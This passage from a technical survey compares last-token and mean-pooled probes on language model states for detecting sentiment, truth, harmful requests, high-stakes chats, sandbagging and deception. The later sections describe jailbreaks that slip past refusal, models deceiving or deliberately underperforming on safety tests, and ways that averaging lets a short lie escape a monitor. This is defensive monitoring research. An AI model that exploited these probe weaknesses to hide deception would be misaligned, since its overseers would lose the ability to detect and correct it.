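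Replacing both the phrases about parties and the commas after them reduced the logit difference by 75%. Replacing only the phrases reduced it by 38%, and replacing only the commas reduced it by 37%. The punctuation mattered more when more text separated the preferences from the rest of the story. Replacing the full stops had 29% of the effect of replacing the phrases before them when there was no text in between, and 115% when 22 irrelevant tokens followed each phrase.

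For real text, they used one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, followed by "Review Sentiment:". They kept only reviews that had at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then removed information from the model's states, a method called ablation:

| What they removed | Drop in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
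| Sentiment direction at all tokens | 71% | 62% |
| Sentiment direction at commas only | 18% | 82% |
| All differences between comma states | 17% | 81% |
| Random directions at all tokens | under 1% | over 99% |

Tigges and colleagues conclude that the commas account for nearly half of the sentiment direction's contribution, because removing the direction there lowered accuracy by 18 points, out of a total drop of 38. Measured by logit difference, the share is only about a quarter (18 of 71). Either share is large for a single punctuation mark, especially since Tigges and colleagues did not specifically choose reviews whose commas end a phrase that expresses sentiment.

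The sentiment of an early clause may therefore stay at that clause's comma, where the last-token readout misses it, until something later in the text makes it useful. In these experiments the prompt included a request for a judgement, which made the stored information useful at the final position. A plain review contains no such request, so if it ends in a full stop, that token may summarise the last clause well but the earlier ones less well.

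The mean includes commas and full stops as well as the emotional words. Punctuation may make up only a tenth of the tokens, but a probe can use a direction along which neutral words vary little. Its output is then close to a tally of favourable and unfavourable clauses. This tally can misjudge a review that praises the acting, music and photography but concludes that the film is boring. Averaging over punctuation alone might reduce the noise from other words, but none of these studies tried it.

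Ablation shows which information the model uses for its own answer. A probe can also use information that doesn't affect that answer, so we can't predict from ablation exactly how well either readout will work.

### Is truth local and sentiment spread out?

Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging doesn't hurt sentiment detection because sentiment is spread over the whole review. If so, the last token should fall further behind as reviews get longer. Di Palma and colleagues compared six readouts in three Llama models, using twelve types of classifier and every layer, and their results allow a rough test of this. Each cell gives the best accuracy with the last token, then the best with any other readout.

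| Dataset | Maximum length | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 132 | 90.09 / 94.00 | 91.77 / 95.23 | 92.73 / 95.79 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 59 | 87.89 / 89.39 | 89.49 / 90.90 | 91.83 / 92.03 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 56 | 93.52 / 94.50 | 95.22 / 95.94 | 95.33 / 96.05 |
| Six emotions | 64 | 68.30 / 78.80 | 69.40 / 82.20 | 68.85 / 86.85 |

The film reviews fit the pattern. The last token trails by 3.1 to 3.9 points on IMDB, which has the longest texts, and by at most 1.5 points on the other two sets. The mean is the best readout on IMDB or within 0.03 points of the best. Di Palma and colleagues selected short reviews instead of cutting long ones, so texts that end mid-sentence can't explain the gap here, though they might for the Yelp reviews.

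The small gaps on SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes are less certain. The comparison is between the last token and the best of five alternatives, one of which concatenates the mean, maximum and minimum into a vector three times as long. SST-2 has 1,821 test sentences, so each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point from sampling alone.

Text length doesn't explain the gap on the emotion dataset. The last token scores 10 to 18 points below mean pooling there, although the texts are about as short as the one-sentence reviews. Most of the best results on this dataset came from the first two layers, where a state still represents little more than its own word. A pooled vector from such a layer is close to a list of the words in the text, which is enough if one word, such as "scared", identifies the emotion. The last token does badly because that word can be anywhere in the text.

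Truth can also be concentrated in a few tokens, and the last token does well when the decisive word is near the end, as it is in Marks and Tegmark's statements and probably in many of the short TruthfulQA answers. In Orgad and colleagues' experiments, where models wrote longer answers, the last token lost much of this advantage. Both truth and sentiment can be stored at punctuation, since Marks and Tegmark found the truth of a statement at its full stop and Tigges and colleagues found sentiment at commas. The difference between truth and sentiment seems to come from the texts, because a factual answer usually makes one claim while a review makes many judgements.

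A readout that learns how to weight tokens should therefore beat both last-token and mean-pooled readouts. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) reports this for IMDB, SST-2 and the emotion dataset, using a small network that learns how to weight the tokens and layers of a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The most flexible version of the network helped most on the emotion dataset.

On IMDB reviews in Gemma-2-9B, Agarwal found an AUROC of 0.921 for a random token's state and 0.922 for the mean. Most positions seem to encode the same judgement, so the spread of information across tokens doesn't alone explain why a mean should beat a single state. A direct test would move the decisive words within a text and keep everything else the same, as in the bridge sentences. None of these studies did that for truth or sentiment.

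## Which readout detects harmful requests and deceptive answers better?

Probes for harmful content, high stakes or deception have mostly worked better when averaging over many tokens than when using only the last one, and by a wider margin than in the truth and sentiment tests. The comparison is more complicated in chat models because the last token of the prompt comes after the user's request, and the state there reflects what the model is about to do at least as much as what the user asked for.

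### Where a chat prompt ends

A chat model is a language model trained to reply to messages. Before the model processes a conversation, software wraps each message in a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark where turns begin and end. If a prompt contains only "How do I pick a lock?", a few template tokens therefore follow the question mark. The question mark and all the template tokens after it have access to the whole request, so the causal mask gives no reason to prefer one of these positions to another.

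In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the state at the last token of the request with the state at the last token of the template. They explain in a forum post about the paper that they chose these two positions because chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens after the request, so refusal seems to form partly at those tokens.

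Harmfulness and refusal normally go together, which makes it hard to tell which of them a state represents. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the model's mistakes. They grouped the states of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it accepted, and then checked which group the mistakes resembled at each position:

| Request | At the end of the request, resembles | At the end of the template, resembles |
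|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Harmful requests | Accepted requests |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless requests | Refused requests |

The hidden state at the end of the request reflects whether the request is harmful, while the one at the end of the template reflects whether the model will refuse. Zhao and colleagues also tried neighbouring positions, but only the state at the end of the request reflected harmfulness.

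They next computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, and added each to the states of harmless requests. Adding either one made the model refuse. To distinguish their effects, they appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm.

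The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence than the result for harmfulness. "No" is a natural way to begin a refusal, so a direction that promotes refusal words would favour that answer whatever the model's judgement. A commenter on the post raised a related doubt, and the researchers agreed that the direction may work at a shallow level by eliciting refusal words.

The distinction matters for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong. A probe trained at the end of the template on ordinary requests can learn to detect refusal, and it will then miss the harmful requests that the model is about to answer.

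Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a detector that uses the harmfulness represented in the model's hidden states. In Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of the persuasive prompts that had bypassed the model's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text. These experiments compare single token positions, so they don't show how well averaging over the request would work.

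### High-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compared six readouts for detecting conversations where a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training texts, most of them short. The six test sets were separate collections, including real chats, medical records and requests for help with mental health problems, and each had equal numbers of high- and low-stakes examples.

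The probes used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. All but the attention probe give each token a single score and differ in how they combine the scores. Suppose that the five tokens of a text score 0, 5, 10, 0 and 0:

| Readout | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Score of the final token | 0 |
| Mean | Average of all scores | 3 |
| Max | Highest score | 10 |
| Max of rolling means | Highest average over neighbouring tokens (two here, 40 in the study) | 7.5 |
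| Softmax | Average with weights proportional to exp(score/5) | 6.7 |
| Attention | Average with separately learned weights | Depends on training |

The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, and about equally well. The attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916 on the test sets, and the mean probe was strongest with few training examples. The last-token probe did poorly throughout. The researchers' forum summary of *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* also lists both maximum rules among the weaker readouts. On one set of medical dialogues, though, the maximum rules nearly matched the best probes, perhaps because a few specific words determine the stakes there.

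McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often requires every token, and that only the three best readouts take every token into account. This can't be the whole explanation, because the last token's state can also draw on every token. Another possible explanation is that when the last token is part of the chat template, its state mostly concerns the coming reply.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (October 2026) helps to test this. It reuses training texts from McKenzie and colleagues with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, but leaves out the template tokens, which made up 53% of the tokens in a training text, so the last token is the end of the message. On 2,984 real conversations, last-token probes still reached an AUROC of only about 0.69, whether they used logistic regression or the mean difference. Mean-pooled probes reached 0.774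 with logistic regression and 0.737 with the mean difference.

The template is therefore not the main problem, at least for this model. Recency bias is more likely, since a conversation about a medical emergency can end with a polite remark. Moving from single messages in training to conversations with several turns lowered every probe's performance by 0.20 to 0.28.

None of these readouts is accurate enough to work alone. At a 1% false-alarm rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Harmless text around a harmful request can also lower the score, even with learned weights. One such prompt asked for a three-day Barcelona itinerary and then for instructions on harassing people in the street.

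### When the decisive word comes last

The October study found the opposite for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. In one example, a user who claims to be a geography professor says that Bishkek is in Germany. The sycophantic reply is "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", and the candid reply ends in "Kyrgyzstan" instead.

The best last-token probe reached an AUROC of 0.976 on the training topics and 0.879 on arithmetic, which was not a training topic. The two mean-pooled probes scored lowest on both. The two replies are identical up to the country's name, so averaging dilutes the difference, as it did for the bridge sentences with a late verdict.

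Much of the score on arithmetic may come from a shortcut, detecting agreement with the user instead of sycophancy. All sycophantic replies agree with the user, but so do 29% of the candid ones in the training data, because the user was right. If that share is the same for arithmetic, a probe that detects only agreement would correctly rank the 71% of candid replies that disagree and guess on the rest, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.86. The last-token probe scored only slightly higher. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* acknowledges that the probes might use this shortcut.

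### Predicting harm from a model's reasoning

The last-token readout loses by the widest margins on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used the model's hidden states over the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. Reading the reasoning is not always enough to predict this, because in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful.

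They tested seven models with four kinds of training data. Across the 28 combinations, the AUROC (multiplied by 100) averaged 72.0 for the last token, 91.3 for the mean and 92.5 for max pooling. The last token was worst in every combination, but its deficit depended heavily on the training data. These are averages over the seven models for three of the four kinds:

| Training data | Last token | Mean | Max pooling |
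|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning on each prompt | 85.5 | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| Messages from safety datasets | 78.7 | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| The same messages inside a question about harm | 70.5 | 93.1 | 92.1 |

With the remaining kind, a template that contained only a response, the last token did little better than guessing.

The last token trails the mean by about 10 points when the probe trains on real reasoning and by about 23 when it trains on messages inside a question. The gap is probably wider in the second case because the training texts end in the words of the question, while the test texts end in the model's own reasoning. A last-token probe is then tested at a kind of position it wasn't trained on. The mean includes many other tokens, so it depends less on how a text ends. This mismatch isn't the only problem, because the last token still trails by about 10 points when the training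 and test data match.

Max pooling did well here, unlike in Sadeghi and Becker's tests. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained their network with max pooling, so the network could learn features whose highest value is informative.

They also applied the probe after every token to get a probe trajectory, a record of how the predicted probability of harm changes as the model reasons. The readouts behave very differently over time:

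- The last-token score changes by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether it crosses a threshold depends largely on when one looks.
- The running mean is smooth but responds more slowly as the text gets longer.
- The cumulative maximum keeps the highest value of each coordinate so far. The final classifier can give a coordinate a negative weight, so the score can fall as well as rise.

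Chrabąszcz and colleagues summarised each trajectory by features such as its average, trend and variability, and trained another classifier on them. This helped most where the original probe failed on new data. For Gemma-4-12B, a probe trained on one safety dataset, WildGuardMix, had an AUROC of 30.7 on another, Aegis, which is worse than guessing. The trajectory classifier reached 80.2 without training on Aegis and 93.3 with it. For Qwen3-4B, the original probe reached 87.5, and the trajectory classifier without Aegis training scored slightly lower, at 86.3.

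The trajectories did not clearly help when the reasoning was misleading. At a 5% false alarm rate, the original probe and the trajectory classifier each caught only about 40% of these cases.

### Averaging token scores to detect deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried to detect answers that a model gives in order to mislead. One of their training sets has two versions of each example. The system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one version and a deceptive person in the other. The model's answer is the same true statement in both.

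Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that each token of the answer is a separate training example, labelled by the system prompt before it. Training omits the last five tokens, so an answer may stop at "The blue whale is the". This prevents the probe from learning whether the completed statement is true.

Labelling every token this way failed in the small truth experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the early tokens of an answer held no information about a later error. Here the cause of the label comes before the answer, so every token's state can reflect it. Averaging therefore also makes sense, because each token's state is a noisy measurement of the same intention.

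Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a new answer by averaging its token scores. In Llama-3.3-70B, their probe distinguished deceptive from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, in situations that included concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety tests. With a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms on unrelated chats, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. They still consider this performance too weak for a robust defence.

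The October study compared the readouts directly, using the same kind of training pairs in Llama-3.1-8B. On two new datasets combined, logistic regression reached 0.722 with mean pooling and 0.571 with the last token. The mean-difference probe reached 0.696 with the last token, so the readout mattered less than the logistic regression results alone suggest. The training answers stopped mid-sentence but the test answers did not, which may have harmed the last-token probes, much as in the reasoning experiment.

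Most of the difficulty came from the Roleplaying dataset, where the honest and deceptive versions contain different answers and the best probe scored only 0.706. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reached 0.964 on this dataset with the 70-billion-parameter model, so the low score may be partly due to the smaller model. In the other dataset, AI Liar, which has only 54 examples, the two versions contain identical answers and differ only in the system prompt, as in training. Every probe except logistic regression with the last token scored above 0.95 on it.

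### Where the average goes wrong

Apollo Research, which developed the original deception probes, lists some of their typical errors. A probe can give a high score to an honest confession of an earlier deception, or the scores of individual tokens can look reasonable while their average misclassifies the response.

Averaging can hide a short lie in a long answer. If a lie takes up ten tokens that score 4 each, and honest tokens score −1, the average is 1.5 in a 20-token answer but −0.75 in a 200-token answer. The second average is lower than that of many honest answers with a few ambiguous words. Taking the maximum instead would catch the lie in both answers, but a single misleading word could cause a false alarm.

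Apollo Research also added a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", and the reply "No" after the model's answer, then trained a probe on the model's states from after this addition. The probe separated deceptive answers from control responses nearly perfectly.

Adding a question after the answer works much like the one-word prompts for embeddings, since it leads the model to gather the relevant information there. The comparison with control responses may be an easier test than separating lies from honest answers in the same situation. The method also needs some extra computation for each answer, since the model has to process the added tokens.

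Another option is to give a monitor the token scores without averaging them. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) compares monitors that have the token scores with monitors that have only the text, and describes the gains in detection as weak but encouraging. Parrack's poster on the study lists eight monitoring methods, including the full average and other aggregation rules.

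According to Natarajan and colleagues, the same study confirmed that the probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive. No aggregation rule can fully correct this, because the problem comes from what the token scores measure.

### How much does the choice of tokens matter?

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes to find out which design choices matter most. They varied the pair of system prompts used in training, the layer, the set of training facts and the tokens of the answer from which the probe takes its states. They then calculated what share of the variation in AUROC each choice explained:

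| Design choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts in training | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The study didn't compare the last token with the mean, so this result doesn't show that the choice between them hardly matters. All five token options were groups of tokens: the first five, the first ten, all except the last five, all except the last ten, and the template tokens. The shares also depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. If they had included a single-token option that did badly, the share for tokens would have been larger.

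The result shows that a poor training contrast can hurt detection more than a poor choice of average. On questions where the model has an incentive to contradict known facts, the standard honest–deceptive prompts gave an AUROC of 0.374, while prompts about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. Across ten datasets, the standard prompts averaged 0.689 and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best prompts for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, although Natarajan and colleagues used the test results to make that choice.

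Probes trained on part of each test dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the information needed to detect deception was present in nearly every case. It is harder to find a direction that works for kinds of deception missing from the training data. *Cross-Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* reports the same difficulty in five models with one to nine billion parameters. Its probes averaged 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from the training dataset but only 0.468 on other datasets.

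### Scoring a reply while the model is writing it

A monitor meant to stop a harmful reply has to act before the reply is complete, because by the final token the user may already have read the instructions. At each step it has only the prompt and the tokens so far, so the "last token" is the newest one. A score from that token alone fluctuates, as seen in the trajectories, and a mean over the whole exchange responds too slowly.

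Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use a sliding-window mean instead. If zₜ is the probe's score at token t, the smoothed score is the average over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose that 2,000 harmless tokens score −1 each. If one alarming word makes the next token score 8, the window's average rises only to about −0.4. If instead the next 16 tokens are harmful and score 3 each, the window's average reaches 3, while the mean over the whole text is still about −0.97. The window's average thus stays negative after an isolated spike but turns positive within a sentence or so of sustained harmful content.

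When the monitor is running, Cunningham and colleagues replace the window with an exponential moving average:

sₜ = γzₜ + (1 − γ)sₜ₋₁

This requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores. With γ = 0.1, a score's weight halves about every seven tokens.

Even with smoothing, training on labels for whole exchanges causes a problem when two exchanges share a long harmless beginning and only one later turns harmful. The causal mask makes their states identical up to that point, so the probe gets the same input with opposite labels. Ordinary training would push its predicted probability of harm for the shared part towards 50%, even though that part is harmless.

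Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each window its own weight in the training loss:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₖ/τ), with the sum over all windows k

With τ = 1 and only two windows, scoring −3 and 3, the lower-scoring window gets about 0.25% of the weight. The probe can therefore rate a harmless beginning as harmless with almost no penalty, even if the exchange later becomes harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to block a reply.

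A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 was tested on about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, mostly attempts to obtain information about weapons. Its threshold allowed it to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it the most. When the probe used states from all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifier models did.

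He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, attribute such false alarms to training that gives a few high-scoring tokens too much influence. A biologist's harmless question can contain the same technical terms as a dangerous one. During training, they average the eight highest window scores, so that a verdict depends on several windows. They also penalise uneven window scores in harmless exchanges. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their method raised the detection rate for harmful exchanges by 35.55% relative to strong streaming probes.

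The averaging rule alone doesn't guarantee that several tokens support the verdict. Each token belongs to up to 16 overlapping windows, so one extreme score can raise all eight of the highest averages. The penalty on uneven scores may therefore be important for suppressing such extremes.

The method's advantage was largest on texts about biological and chemical weapons, which averaged about 3,000 tokens. It trailed the strongest probe by up to 1.4% on the high-stakes datasets of McKenzie and colleagues, where texts averaged about 300 tokens. Most of the competing probes there, including the plain mean, can't score an exchange until it is complete.

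## Why do comparisons of the two readouts disagree?

When EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained last-token and mean-pooled probes on the same models, the mean-pooled probes generally did better on one collection of datasets and the last-token probes on another. The tasks explain part of such disagreements. The rest comes from how researchers train the probes, which tokens and layers they use, and sometimes from mistakes.

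### Opposite winners in one study

EleutherAI used two small models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, at three layers each. The mean did better on MOSAIC, a collection of ordinary classification tasks such as sorting news articles by topic, recognising jailbreak prompts and working out what a bank's customer is asking for. The last token did better on a collection from a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, who looked for individual neurons that respond to particular features. EleutherAI doesn't explain why the result reversed.

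The choice of optimiser also affected the results. Mean-pooled probes did better when trained with LBFGS than with AdamW, which is more common for neural networks. EleutherAI also tested attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. Attention probes with eight sets of weights always beat mean-pooled probes trained with AdamW, but only usually beat those trained with LBFGS. A study that used only AdamW would therefore have underestimated mean pooling.

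An attention probe can in principle copy a last-token probe by learning to prefer late positions so strongly that all the weight falls on the final token. Yet on the datasets from Gurnee and colleagues, attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes. A readout may therefore lose a comparison because it did not learn to use information that was available to it.

### What PoolBench found

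PoolBench, a benchmark by Agarwal, covers 19 readouts, 17 concepts and three models. The concepts include sentiment in film reviews, toxicity, bureaucratic style and the use of conditional sentences. Most texts have 300 to 500 tokens. These are average AUROCs for six of the readouts:

| Readout | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of four chunk means | 0.780 | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.780 |
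| Mean | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| Random token | 0.766 | 0.772 | 0.757 | 0.765 |
| Last token | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.764 |
| Max pooling | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.739 | 0.748 |
| First token | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.502 |

Mean pooling scores only 0.006 higher than the last token on average, and in Llama the last token scores higher. Agarwal reports that the last token is significantly worse than the top readout, which splits a text into four chunks, averages each chunk and then averages the four results. The test compares average ranks and requires a gap of 8.07 places for significance. The last token ranks 8.42 places below the chunked average but only 6.15 below the plain mean, so the test doesn't establish that the plain mean is better than the last token.

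Results for single concepts differ much more:

| Concept | Llama: last | Mean | Random | Gemma: last | Mean | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic style | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Film review sentiment | 0.934 | 0.878 | 0.877 | 0.905 | 0.922 | 0.921 |
| Frustration | 0.870 | 0.874 | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.877 | 0.876 |
| Toxicity | 0.834 | 0.905 | 0.895 | 0.852 | 0.923 | 0.895 |
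| Conditional sentences | 0.693 | 0.416 | 0.417 | 0.753 | 0.421 | 0.420 |

Bureaucratic style shows almost everywhere in a text, so nearly any readout detects it. For sentiment, the last token scores 0.056 higher than the mean in Llama but 0.017 lower in Gemma on the same reviews. One possible reason is that Agarwal used layer 31 in Llama, close to the top of the model, and layer 28 of 42 in Gemma. Agarwal chose the layer where the plain mean scored best in each model, which gives the mean an advantage over the last token.

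The choice of readout mattered less than the method for computing the probe's direction. Averaged over all readouts, the mean-difference method scored 0.737 and the RepE method scored 0.591. This gap is about nine times the gap between the chunked average and the last token. Two studies that use the same readout but different methods can therefore disagree more than two readouts within one study.

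### Reasons to doubt some of the scores

Some of PoolBench's scores don't fit its published formulas. Averaging the means of four equal chunks gives exactly the plain mean. If the length isn't a multiple of four, the last chunk is slightly shorter, but in a text of 300 tokens or more this changes a token's weight by only about 3%. That can hardly explain the gap between the chunked average's score of 0.534 for conditional sentences in Gemma and the plain mean's 0.421. The code may have done something else, such as joining the four chunk means into one longer vector.

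The random-token scores are also suspicious. In Llama and Gemma, they are usually within 0.005 of the mean-pooled scores on long texts, even for concepts on which the last token scores very differently. A single token's state should be much noisier than an average over hundreds, so the code may have averaged a random sample of tokens instead of picking one. The tie between mean pooling and a random token on film reviews is therefore weak evidence that a single position is enough.

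Five concepts, including hedging and causation, have AUROCs of roughly 0.4. Agarwal describes these scores as near chance and concludes that the models' states lack the information, but this doesn't explain why the scores are consistently below 0.5. For these concepts, the negative texts are mostly copies of the positive ones with marker words such as "because" removed. If one version of a text was used for training and the other for testing, the probe trained on a near-copy of the test text with the opposite label, which would push it towards the wrong answer.

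The scores for conditional sentences may have a similar flaw. Averaging over the last four tokens gave 0.748 in Llama and 0.811 in Gemma, while averaging over the last 16 gave 0.592 and 0.714. Conditional sentences can occur anywhere in a text, so a signal concentrated in the final tokens suggests that the rewriting changed how the texts end.

Agarwal also writes that the chunked average beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 on every concept of medium difficulty in every model. But in the benchmark's detailed results for Llama, the last token beat the chunked average by 0.037 for sentiment and by 0.200 for conditional sentences.

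### A model of signal and noise

A simple model illustrates why neither readout can be better on every task. Suppose a fixed probe gives each of a text's n tokens a score made up of a signal and random noise. The signal is the average difference between the scores of positive and negative texts at that position. The noise has the same standard deviation σ at every position.

Let s be the signal at the last token and m the average signal over all tokens. Averaging n independent noise terms shrinks their standard deviation to σ/√n, so the mean separates the classes better when

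m · √n > s

For a text of 25 tokens, mean pooling does better than the last-token readout if the tokens' average signal is more than 0.2 times the last token's signal. Early tokens can therefore help even if each one carries much less signal than the last.

Noise in real hidden states is unlikely to be independent. An unusual topic may raise the scores of all tokens in a text, and averaging doesn't remove an error that they all share. If the noise at any two positions has correlation ρ, the condition becomes

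m > s · √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With n = 25 and ρ = 0.5, the average signal must now exceed 0.72 times the last token's signal. Longer texts barely lower this threshold, because it never falls below √0.5, or about 0.71.

Suppose the last token's signal equals σ, the average signal across tokens is half as large, and the noise is normally distributed. The last token then has an AUROC of 0.76. The mean has an AUROC of 0.96 if the noise is independent across tokens, but 0.69 if the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between tokens. The noise correlation can therefore change which readout does better, even when each token's signal stays the same.

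The correlation also depends on the probe. A probe trained on averaged states can learn to ignore a direction that reflects only the topic, if the training texts cover enough topics. If the texts all share one topic, training does not penalize the probe for using that direction.

Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Me Wisely*, derive a similar factor of √n from the architecture. For a one-layer transformer, they prove upper limits on how much a small change in the input can change the output. The limit is √n times smaller for the mean than for the last token. They treat a low limit as a sign of expressivity, the ability to tell different texts apart, but their measure captures only stability. A model that gives every text the same vector would get a perfect score. If the mean is less sensitive to noise, it may also be less sensitive to changes in meaning, such as an added "not".

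The results of their experiments depend strongly on the task. The first row gives rank correlations with human ratings, and the other rows give accuracy in percent. For next-token prediction, an answer counts as correct if the right token is among the top ten.

| Task | Mistral-7B: last | Mean | Llama-3-8B: last | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.514 | 0.635 | 0.017 | 0.624 |
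| Questions to a bank | 74.8 | 88.2 | 45.1 | 87.6 |
| Classifying tweets | 56.7 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 67.3 |
| Next-token prediction | 89.9 | 61.0 | 90.6 | 56.0 |

The last token's lead in the final row is expected because pretraining trains the last state to predict the next token. Ennadir and colleagues also trained a readout with one learned weight per position. In Mistral, the weights were nearly equal for text classification, but most of the weight was on the final token for next-token prediction.

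### When one token carries the signal

Averaging can hide a strong signal in one token, as with the short lie in a long answer. If one token scores +9 and 99 others score −0.1 each, the mean is

(9 − 99 × 0.1) / 100 = −0.009

If a probe scores one decisive token +9 and every other token −0.1, the mean is positive only in texts of 90 tokens or fewer. A study of short messages and a study of long documents could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same probe. The last-token readout gives +9 if the decisive token comes last and −0.1 otherwise.

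The order of operations can also change the result. For a fixed linear probe, averaging the states is equivalent to averaging the token scores, but not to averaging the token probabilities, which usually come from a nonlinear function, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Compare the 100-token text above with a text in which every token scores −0.05:

| Text | Average score | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
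| One token at +9, the others at −0.1 | −0.009 | 0.480 |
| All tokens at −0.05 | −0.050 | 0.488 |

The text with the outlier ranks higher by average score but lower by average probability, because the sigmoid turns +9 into just under 1, which limits how much it can raise the average. A change in ranking can change the AUROC, so two papers that both describe "averaging the probe's output" may report different results for the same probe.

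Scaling each state to length 1 before averaging also changes the result, because large states then have less influence than in a plain mean. Training the probe on single tokens instead of averages changes the result too.

### One template with opposite effects

An experiment from September 2026 shows how much a comparison can depend on the format of the test texts. The researcher trained two deception probes for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 287 role-playing answers and tested them on 912 answers to multiple-choice questions. Some of the test answers were examples of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. One probe used the mean over the whole answer, and the other used the mean over its final four tokens.

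The researcher then replaced each test answer with a fixed sentence, "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the option that the original answer had selected. The AUROCs were as follows:

| Readout | Original answers | Fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the whole answer | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Mean over the final four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

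The four-token readout was far ahead with the original answers, but the whole-answer readout was slightly ahead with the template. The two changes differ by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). The difference was 0.395 after the researcher corrected an error in how the training answers were split.

Despite the score of 0.221, the averaged states apparently do differ between the two classes, but in the opposite direction from the role-playing answers. Reversing the probe's output would raise the score to 0.779, though a user wouldn't know to do this without labelled sandbagging examples.

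Besides changing the format, the template removed the reasoning that had led to the "deceptive" label and always put the selected option near the end. The template sentence itself may express no deception, so it is unclear what a good probe should detect in it. Neither readout worked on the template, as both scored below 0.5.

The result may not extend to other models either. The researcher chose the four-token window using data from another Llama model. In early tests with Gemma-2-9B, the template had almost no effect on the whole-answer readout. The probes may also have detected the subject of the questions, because a question's source dataset predicted its label with an AUROC of 0.946.

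### Very large states at the first token

A few hidden states contain values far larger than the rest, which can distort a mean. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) locates these values in LLaMA-2 7B at the first token and the first full stop. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they reach about 400 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. They occur in only a few coordinates, and the model uses them to direct attention towards the tokens where they appear. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that normalisation turns the affected states into nearly constant vectors, so they contain little information about the particular text.

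Suppose one coordinate is 400 at the first token and 0 at all others. Its mean over a text of n tokens is 400/n, which is 20 when n is 20 and 1 when n is 400, so the mean-pooled coordinate measures text length. If deceptive answers in a training set tend to be longer than honest ones, a mean-pooled probe can score well by using this coordinate and then fail on answers of equal length.

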